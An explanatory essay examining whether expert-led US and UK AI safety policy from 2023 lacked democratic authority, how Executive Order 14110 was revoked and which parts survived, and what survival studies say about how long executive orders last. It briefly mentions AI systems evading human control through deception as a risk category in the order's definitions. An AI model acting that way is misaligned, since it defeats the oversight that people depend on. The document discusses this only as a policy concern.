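# Democratic legitimacy and durability of AI policy made without public mobilization

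## How early AI safety policy was made, and the argument about it

AI safety policy consists of the rules, agreements and public institutions governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and people losing control of the systems they build. In the United States and Britain, most of the first measures date from 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Political leaders and their staffs adopted them after talks with researchers and company executives, without a vote in the legislature or a large campaign among voters demanding them.

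Critics argue that AI safety measures made without public mobilization lack democratic authority and therefore do not survive a change of government. Defenders of expert-led policymaking answer that mass politics would have made the measures worse.

The dispute concerns two ways of influencing a government. *Expert access* is influence that people gain by advising, briefing or working for officials. *Public mobilization* is organized action by large numbers of people (voting on an issue, protest, campaigning, ballot measures) that can reward or punish politicians. A professor uses expert access when she briefs a minister, and takes part in public mobilization when she marches with fifty thousand others in the minister's constituency.

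### The instruments

A **voluntary company commitment** is a public promise, usually negotiated with officials, that the company has no legal obligation to keep.

An **executive order** is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It applies to private firms only where an existing law gives the president power over them, and a later president can revoke it by signing another.

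**Agency guidance** is advice that nobody has to follow. An example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released six months before the announcement covered in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). An **agency rule** is binding, and an agency can issue one only if a law gives it the power to. The agency usually has to publish a draft and take public comments, both to adopt the rule and to withdraw it.

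A **statute** is a law that a legislature passes. Only another law can repeal it, or a court strike it down.

Roughly speaking, agency rules are harder to undo than executive orders, and statutes are harder to undo than rules. Company commitments don't fit this scale well, because a president can't revoke a company's promise and can only stop asking about it.

### How the 2023 measures came about

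Early AI safety policy began with commitments from companies. In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups in July. On July 21 seven companies (those four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta) announced the commitments at the White House.

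The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would have their systems security-tested before release, partly by independent experts. This was an early form of *pre-release testing*, which means checking a powerful AI model for dangerous capabilities before it becomes available. The companies would also share information about risks, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' limits, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

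O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that the companies' promises left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Officials meant the promises as a stopgap. According to the text that OpenAI, a signatory, published in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies intend them to hold "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The same clause appears in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), from a further round that September. Congress passed no such law while Biden was in office.

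The executive order followed on October 30. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that the Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings and the president's science advisers at two more. Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that a tool could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. He also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, which his deputy chief of staff thought had given him more to worry about. "We can't move at a normal government pace," he told his staff. Barack Obama helped by talking to company leaders, academics, advocates and members of Congress, aides told Landers and Barr (2023) in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*. Among other things, the order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump repealed it on returning to office in January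 2025, and Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress condemned the repeal as dangerous (*CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*).

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates for both the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This is the interpretation of a single commentator, though one who sympathizes with the advocates' aims.

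### Fellows, drafters and advisers

Outside money also helped staff the offices writing policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped unveil a plan for licensing AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network was drawing Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would bind companies sooner.

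Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit behind the fellowships, rejected the charge in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, then lets them and their host offices choose each other and decide what the fellows will work on. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot argued more broadly that a government without its own technical staff ends up relying on the companies.

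The placements prove access but do not show what any fellow changed. Horizon's answer deals only with instructions, and a foundation can shift a debate without giving any, by paying people who already share its worries.

The evidence about who drafted the order is more direct, but it comes from a hostile source. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, demanded records from the RAND Corporation, a large research organization. He cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts for the order, especially for Section 4, which contains the testing and reporting duties. He added that all six recommendations from a RAND official's Senate testimony had appeared in the order, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on the potential risks of advanced AI.

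RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND helped draft the order, and a spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter reflects the case he was building that the order threatened free speech. Still, both sides agree that RAND contributed, though they differ over how much it wrote.

Before leading RAND, Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and worked in the Biden White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan from the center to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the federal government reimbursed it, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan replied that he had followed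 every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same hiring law. His reply is fair on propriety, but the circle of people involved was still narrow. Matheny also sat on Horizon's board, and Zwetsloot had helped launch the Georgetown center.

Other interests also had access. Boak and O'Brien reported that labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address real-world harms such as biased algorithms. Because unions have members who vote, this pressure was the closest thing to public mobilization in the order's history. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. New policy groups were opening in Washington, some funded by Open Philanthropy and at least one by its own founder, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in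 Washington*. Private access can stop a measure as well as start one, as Kahn reported in May 2026 in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

Most of this became public because journalists or senators investigated. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) suggests how much stays out of public view. Charbel-Raphael, who co-founded the French AI safety center CeSIA, estimates that 70% of the center's work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters that are each written for a single policymaker, and guesses that the share is 90% for policy work inside administrations. Even Charbel-Raphael often does not know who was responsible for a particular outcome, such as convincing Sunak or including civil society in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI, when officials had planned to work only with industry.

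An adviser who arrives with a prepared message, the "bazooka" approach, may get one meeting. It is more useful to find out what the official is working on that month and send a short note about it, even if it is a side topic. Months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's main concern. On this account, two or three people in the French executive matter more than the whole parliament.

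Charbel-Raphael has an obvious stake in the value of such work, but concedes that CeSIA was absent from most of the meetings and that outside pressure may have made the access possible. Most tellingly, Charbel-Raphael writes, against that interest, that access to the executive depends on who holds office and "most likely evaporates on election day", whereas influence through legislatures and public pressure is slower but lasts better. Private access also makes accountability harder, since citizens can hardly object to a memo that only one person reads.

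### The argument, step by step

The case against policy of this kind has four steps:

1. The public did not authorize these measures.
2. So they had no defenders able to make repeal costly.
3. New governments repeal what is cheap to repeal.
4. So the measures will not last.

The first step depends on what "authorize" means. Voters elected Biden, which gave his administration general authority to govern. A *mandate* is narrower. It is public authorization for a particular policy, and nobody had campaigned on testing AI models. The public was uneasy, and *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) presents the order as a response to "growing public anxiety". But people can be anxious about an issue without ever voting on it. *Salience* is the weight people give an issue when they vote, as distinct from the side they take when a pollster asks.

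The second step follows less directly from the first than the "so" suggests, and it needs its own evidence. A policy is protected by a *constituency*, a group that benefits from it or cares about it and can defend it. Campaigning is one way to build such a group, but companies may also come to prefer a rule they have already paid to follow, and agencies get used to having a program. A movement, meanwhile, can disband after it wins.

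Step three also has a gap. Being easy to repeal does not give anyone a reason to repeal a measure, and a new president has little reason to revoke one that nobody minds. The step works best where a measure is both easy to undo and identified with the other party. Third Way (2026), a center-left think tank, described the result as guardrails going up and coming down "simply by the stroke of a pen". In April 2024, in a passage that Cruz's letter quotes, two RAND colleagues of the drafters warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

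The rival claim is that public campaigns can make the policy itself worse. Good testing policy depends on which models an evaluator examines, for which dangers and how early, and few voters will ever hold a view on that. A campaign needs a simpler demand, and it needs allies, who bring demands of their own. Lawmakers then write the coalition's demands into law, and these may fit the risk poorly. Charbel-Raphael argues that campaigners who hold out for a moratorium on AI development pass over more modest requests that could succeed, such as mandatory incident reporting. Leicht warns safety advocates against allying with opponents of data centers, because the advocates would be blamed for whatever the alliance produced. Speed also matters, and the EU had deliberated over its AI law for more than two years when Biden signed an order that had taken months.

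This does not contradict the four steps. Perhaps expert access produces better-designed measures than mobilization does, but ones that don't last as long. A government would then have to decide how much quality to give up for each additional year a measure lasts.

### Legitimacy and durability

The complaint about democratic authority is a moral one. *Legitimacy* is the right to make binding decisions, and whether a government had that right is a question of justification, which polls can't settle. The four steps are a prediction, which would be wrong if an unauthorized measure found powerful supporters and lasted for decades. The moral complaint would be just as strong in that case. A short life doesn't prove that a measure was illegitimate either, since a supporter of democracy may well think the system is working when one elected president revokes another's order.

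*Perceived legitimacy*, the belief among citizens or officials that a decision was rightfully made, connects democratic legitimacy to durability. Surveys and experiments can measure it, and opponents of a policy can use doubts about it as a reason for repeal. A National Review opinion piece, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), attacked the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, as "an unaccountable new regulator" funded with $10 million meant for upgrading government technology. The institute issued no binding rules, so "regulator" overstated its power, but it was natural to ask who had approved it.

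"Last" also has two meanings. *Durability on paper* is how long a measure formally stays in force. *Durability in substance* is how long the activity it requires continues, under whatever name or legal instrument. Either can outlast the other. A company may leave a promise on its website long after it has stopped keeping it. The institute's work, by contrast, outlasted the 2023 order. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in May 2026, more than a year after the order ended, Fortune (2026) reported that the center had completed over 40 evaluations and had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release.

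## What a new government can undo: the 2023 US order taken apart

Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, lasted 448 days, until Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, a few hours after taking office. Much of what federal agencies had built on it stayed in place, some of it under a new name. Whether each piece survived depended mostly on its legal form and on whether anyone in the new administration wanted it.

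### What revocation does

A president can revoke an executive order immediately, without giving notice, inviting comments or satisfying a court that the reasons are good. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 imposes such duties on federal agencies, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Act. Trump revoked Order 14110 on the first day of his second term through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), which listed it as item (ggg), between orders on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* gives the list's total as 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

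Revoking the order ends its instructions to the agencies but does not cancel what they have already done. Finished reports stand, and guidance stays in place until the agency that issued it withdraws or replaces it, which usually requires only a new document.

A final rule is much harder to remove. The agency has to take public comments on the repeal, answer the serious ones, and issue a new final rule. People harmed by the change can then sue, and a court will judge whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Two Supreme Court cases show what that test involves.

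The first, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), was about car safety. Under President Carter, the Department of Transportation had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Under President Reagan, it rescinded the requirement, reasoning that most carmakers would choose belts that drivers could detach. The Court threw out the rescission because an agency must look at the relevant evidence and explain its choice, and the department hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags if detachable belts were the problem. In a partial dissent, four justices added that a change of administration brought about by voters is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits.

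The second case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program that shielded from deportation roughly 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The Department of Homeland Security created DACA by memo in 2012, without a rulemaking, and Trump's first administration tried to end it by memo in 2017. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court set that decision aside by five votes to four. The department had not considered ending the work permits while keeping the protection from deportation, and it had ignored how much people had come to rely on the program. The ruling left the department free to try again with better reasons. It also showed that a policy made quietly within the executive branch can gain some legal protection if enough people come to rely on it. Few people relied on the AI order in this way.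 Its main duty fell on companies, which could hardly sue over no longer having to submit reports.

An office created without a statute is less secure than a rule. It lasts only as long as it has funding and someone to run it, and the head of its department can rename, shrink or close it.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and had the president's advisers review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that stood in the way of that goal, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", or propose to do so. An agency rescinding a final rule would therefore still have to meet the test in *State Farm*. Until agencies could finish these changes, they were to grant every exemption that the existing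 rules allowed. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on AI.

Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that the new order was "a placeholder" and that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the repeal on the first day. If that is right, the work stopped before any review began, because officials could see what their new superiors wanted.

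### What happened to each part

The main pieces of Order 14110 fared as follows.

| Provision | Legal basis | State at revocation | Fate | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs and safety test results | Defense Production Act | In force; Commerce had run one mandatory survey | Ended at once | None that is mandatory; voluntary testing agreements |
| Commerce rule making the reports quarterly | Defense Production Act | Proposed in September 2024 | Never became final | None |
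| Budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI | The order, plus earlier statutes | In force | Stayed until April 2025 | Two new memos with most of the same safeguards |
| NIST guidance on AI risk and testing | NIST's general powers; voluntary | Largely finished | Stayed available | Further guidance under new names |
| AI Safety Institute | A Commerce Department decision; no statute | Operating | Survived with a revised mission | The same office, renamed in 2025 and 2026 |
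| Rule against discrimination by AI in health programs | Affordable Care Act | Final | Beyond the reach of the revocation | None needed |

The reporting duty came closest to regulating AI developers, and it was the clearest loss. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or other mass-casualty weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

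Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

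Developers above the threshold could release models without the government's permission, but they had to tell it about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.

The power to demand all this came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry to judge whether it can support national defense. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how reliable and secure the models were. That is a broad reading of the Act, and no court ruled on it while the reporting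 duty was in force.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, just inside its 90-day deadline. On September 11, 2024, it proposed a rule to create a permanent reporting system. Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and their plans for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports with nothing new. The draft also narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

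Comments closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the election, and the rule never became final. Both the rulemaking and the duty to submit test results stopped on January 20, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reprinted a list of Commerce's planned rules that September, and the reporting rule was still on it under "final rule stage", probably through an oversight. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the duty with another order as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

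A final rule might have saved it for a while, but Commerce acted late. The Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress, by simple majorities and with the president's signature, cancel rules that agencies finished in roughly the last months of the previous Congress. In 2025 that window reached back to about August 2024, before Commerce had published its draft, so any final rule would have fallen within it.

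An administration can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days, expanding worldwide licensing for exports of advanced chips. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to start, the department told its staff not to enforce them and promised to formally rescind the rule later, according to BTW Media. A draft of a further chip rule reached White House review, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026. Export controls are unusual because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary rulemaking procedure. But courts seldom second-guess a decision not to enforce a rule of any kind, which makes non-enforcement attractive to a government that doesn't want to defend a repeal.

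The health rule had a firmer legal basis, the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health programs, so revoking the AI order did not weaken it. Defense One (2024) listed the rule among the order's results, but the Department of Health and Human Services had proposed it in 2022, before the order was issued.

Something similar is true of the order's provisions on cloud computing, which directed Commerce to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. They relied on emergency economic powers and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The order's instruction ended, but the emergency "remains in effect", Trump told Congress in a message printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28*, so a future president who wants such reports can use the same legal powers.

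### The memos that came back

The budget office's memos cover the government's own use of AI, for example in deciding who gets a benefit. They do not apply to the companies that build advanced models. They are still the best place to see what the new administration objected to, because it had to review them and decide what to keep.

The replacement memos kept much of the originals. The originals date from March and September 2024 and the replacements from April 3, 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), so the budget office missed its 60-day deadline by a week and a half. The 2024 memo had put sensitive uses into two groups, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The 2025 memo has a single group, "high-impact", which FedScoop found to be similar in definition and process. Agencies must still test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them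 afterwards, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley. They must still stop uses that fail the requirements, and can still apply for waivers. They must also publish compliance plans and update their inventories of AI uses every year, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

The changes mostly eased the demands on agencies. Under the old memo, agencies were supposed to halt non-compliant uses by December 2024, and the new one gave them another year. Chief AI officers kept their posts, but a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk recast them as "change agents and AI advocates". Mintz (2025), also a law firm, concluded that the memos removed requirements that might slow adoption while keeping certain safeguards for civil rights and privacy. The new memo dropped the 2024 memo's separate duties to look for algorithmic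 discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable.

One reason for the continuity is that Trump had taken this approach in his first term. Brookings traced it through three administrations, starting with his orders from that term. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed, also required the budget office to issue guidance of this kind, so revoking the memos without replacing them would have left that duty unmet. The reporting requirement for developers rested on a law that allowed, but did not require, a president to ask for the information.

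NIST's guidance fared well because most of it was out by the summer of 2024 and it was voluntary, so companies could go on using it whoever was president. The order had given the institute 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, another on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. In its July 2025 action plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework, but the technical work continued. In late 2026 NIST was taking comments, until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The 2023 order had asked for guidance on much the same subject, evaluating models' harmful capabilities.

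Observers disagreed at the time about how much the repeal had changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* said it had "little substantive impact", since agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported an immediate halt to key safety and transparency requirements for developers. Both were right about different parts of the order. Most of it consisted of assignments with deadlines, and a president can't revoke work that an agency has already completed. But the reporting duty was supposed to continue indefinitely, and it mattered most to people worried about advanced AI, so counting the provisions affected understates what the repeal changed.

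### One office, three names

Trump could not abolish the AI Safety Institute by revoking a clause of Order 14110, because the order prompted the institute's creation but did not name it. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after the order was signed and put it inside NIST. The January 2025 replacement order did not settle the institute's future, and its staff waited for four months. The administration also left the institute out of the delegation to an AI summit in Paris.

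In late May 2025, two sources told Axios that the office would get a new name (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). An early draft of the press release left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change the following Tuesday, "safety" had been dropped from the name, and the office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of Lutnick's statement, on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI and would continue to evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

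The group that had called the January order a placeholder was pleased. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gives the group's view that the core mission survived because lawmakers, industry groups and the public supported it across party lines. The group advocates for the office to last, so it has an interest in saying this. But at least one program did continue. A task force the institute had set up to test models for national security risks, with members from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency among others, was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

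The institute's second renaming followed an executive order, signed by Trump in September 2026, that made "super intelligence" the official term for the technology (Talking Points Memo, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The renaming had nothing to do with its record or with a change of government. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the new term as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how people talk about AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate.

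NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's duties. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Supporters of the 2023 institute would recognize these duties. Newer ones include assessing rivals' systems, and the center has published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Although it began as a safety institute, the center is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

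So the office and its testing work have lasted. It is harder to tell from a mission statement whether the office is as independent and well staffed as it was. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask about this, citing recent changes in the center's leadership and staff. Because the office has no statute of its own, any commerce secretary could also rename it a third time or close it.

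### Why the order fell

The people who revoked the order objected to its content, or to what they took its content to be, and did not say that it lacked public authorization. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) called the order "dangerous" in the platform it adopted the following July, and said that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control".

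The revocation order comes slightly closer. Its opening passage accuses the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and unpopularity and illegality are at least related to legitimacy. But the passage then discusses diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

The closest thing to a complaint about authority came from outside the campaign. The R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes Adam Thierer, of that free-market institute, as saying that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Thierer objected that Biden had tried to act without Congress. Legislation would have met that objection even if the public had barely noticed it, but a mass movement behind the executive order would not have. Trump also used an executive order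 to replace Biden's.

Partisanship explains more of the revocation. The order was revoked in a batch of 78, under a preamble about other subjects, and within months the new administration had reissued much of the agencies' work under its own name. A party that objected to all of the order's substance would have kept less of it. Before the election, Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade association for software companies, had told Fortune (2024) that there was "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches.

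But partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because somebody had evidently sorted Biden's AI orders into those that had to go at once and those that could wait. Trump's first-day list included an order that Biden had signed on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. Yet Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) points out that the list omitted two other Biden orders from that same week, one on building data centers for AI and one on cybersecurity with a section on AI. Trump revoked the data center order in July 2025, when he had his own ready, and amended the cybersecurity order.

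Some of the pressure on the 2023 order came from investors who objected to its substance. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on the board of Meta, opposed the government scrutiny that the computing threshold triggered and said he feared onerous rules would hold America back while China pressed on. His business partner Ben Horowitz read the platform's repeal pledge aloud on their podcast, said it "sounds like a good plan to me", and mentioned that the two of them had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Fortune's report shows that opponents of the order had the same kind of private access as the people who had helped to write it. It does not establish that the dinner changed anything, since Trump had promised to repeal the order months before.

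The repeal had a stronger claim to democratic authority than the order in one respect, because Trump had told voters about it beforehand. His pledge was public for almost a year before the election and in his party's platform for four months, and he carried it out on his first day in office. Biden had made no comparable pledge about the order. If a mandate means that a candidate announced a policy and then won, Trump had one for the repeal.

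The mandate was thin, though. The platform opens with twenty promises in capital letters, and AI is not among them. The pledge comes in the third chapter, under the heading "Champion Innovation", between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space. Fortune noted that AI had not yet become a top concern for voters, and Trump mentioned it once in his 92-minute convention speech, in connection with electricity. Very few people can have voted for him in order to end the reporting of training runs. On a stricter definition, which requires voters to have had the policy in mind, neither president had a mandate. Critics can fault the order for lacking one, but on either definition the repeal has little more than a formal advantage.

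The other orders Trump revoked along with the AI order suggest that public mobilization would not have saved it. His first-day order also revoked Biden's main orders on climate change and racial equity, subjects that had brought huge crowds into the streets and on which Biden had campaigned in 2020. It revoked his order ending the Justice Department's use of private prisons, another campaign promise, and one on lowering drug prices. All of these had organized supporters. Trump also revoked Biden's order on carrying out the energy provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act, but the statute itself stayed in force until Congress cut it back the following July.

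## How long executive measures last: the statistics

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, but one case can't show how long executive measures usually last. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders signed between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked about 75% of them. At first sight, this counts against the critics, because far fewer orders would be left if new governments repealed whatever was easy to repeal.

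The 75% figure is accurate but a poor guide to how long AI policy will last. It covers orders on subjects as different as pay scales and land for target practice, and an order counts as surviving even if nobody has acted on it for fifty years.

### Survival analysis

Researchers who study how long policies last use *survival analysis*, a method borrowed from medicine. Epidemiologists use it to work out how long patients live with an illness and whether a treatment helps, as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* explains in introducing a study of repealed laws.

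The *survival function*, written S(t), is the share of orders still in force t years after signing. If 80 out of 100 orders are in force after ten years, S(10) is 0.8. The *hazard rate* is the risk of revocation at a given age among orders that have lasted that long. If presidents revoke four of those 80 orders in the eleventh year, the hazard rate for that year is 4/80, or 5%.

If the hazard h were the same every year, the share of orders surviving t years, S(t), would equal (1 − h)^t. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript about changes to orders issued from 1955 to 2013, puts the average annual chance of revocation at 1.1%. At that constant rate, 96% of orders would survive four years and 80% would survive twenty. Real hazards change with an order's age and with who is president, so researchers estimate how they vary instead of using one average.

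An average lifetime is hard to calculate when some orders are still in force, because nobody knows yet when they will end. Treating an order signed a month before the data stop as permanent overstates how long orders last. Leaving out all surviving orders understates it, because only orders that have ended remain in the sample. Survival analysis treats surviving orders as unfinished, or *right-censored*, observations. Each one counts among the orders at risk for every year in which researchers observed it, then drops out of the calculation without counting as a revocation.

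A bad sample can be just as misleading. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the US government agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 out of 421 had gone. Scholars took this as evidence that agencies are nearly immortal. But Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's method missed every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

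Most of the studies below use a Cox model, which estimates how much a given feature multiplies the hazard, whatever the hazard is at each age. If a feature lowers the hazard by 20%, an order with that feature has four-fifths of the risk it would otherwise have in any year, which is not the same as lasting 20% longer.

### What shortens an order's life

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017), the first large statistical study of the subject, applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. It distinguished between the traits an order has when it is signed and the political conditions that change around it.

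One trait fixed at signing is whether the president's opponents controlled Congress. A president facing an opposing Congress tends to write a more moderate order, so a successor has less to object to. Another is the order's legal authority, which Thrower measured by whether the order cited a statute passed within the preceding year. The main condition that changes afterward is how far the current president disagrees with the one who signed the order.

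According to Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of study notes on the article, divided government at signing lowered an order's risk of revocation by 20%, and recent statutory authority lowered it by 30%. Foreign policy orders had a 24% lower risk than domestic ones. The risk rose when the other party held the presidency and fell in election years.

Biden's AI order was mixed on these traits. Republicans held the House when he signed it, which should have helped it last. But it was mainly a domestic order, and its most important requirement relied on a law from the Korean War.

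The effect sizes are less certain than they look. Lowande and Poznansky checked Thrower's data and found 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president, mostly in years when the presidency changed hands. Correcting these errors left the results broadly similar, but most of the main effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero depending on which control variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent, so the effect of a change of party deserves more confidence than the 20% figure for divided government.

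### What the 75% contains

Lowande and Poznansky argue that many orders survive, even though revoking them is easy, because some have results a later president can't undo, which leaves little to gain from revoking them. The government can't easily take back land it has sold, and it can't make a published document secret again. They classed an order as having "immutable" outcomes if it released assets or personnel for good, physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or people to a specific purpose. About 41% of orders met at least one condition. Excluding ceremonial orders, presidents had revoked 21% of the immutable group and 30% of the rest.

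One of their cases shows that a policy can outlast the order that created it. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including grenade launchers, bayonets and tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the police had returned the equipment and the Defense Department had scrapped most of it. The value of controlled equipment in circulation fell from about $1.17 billion when Obama left office to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018, so the revocation did not put more of it into circulation.

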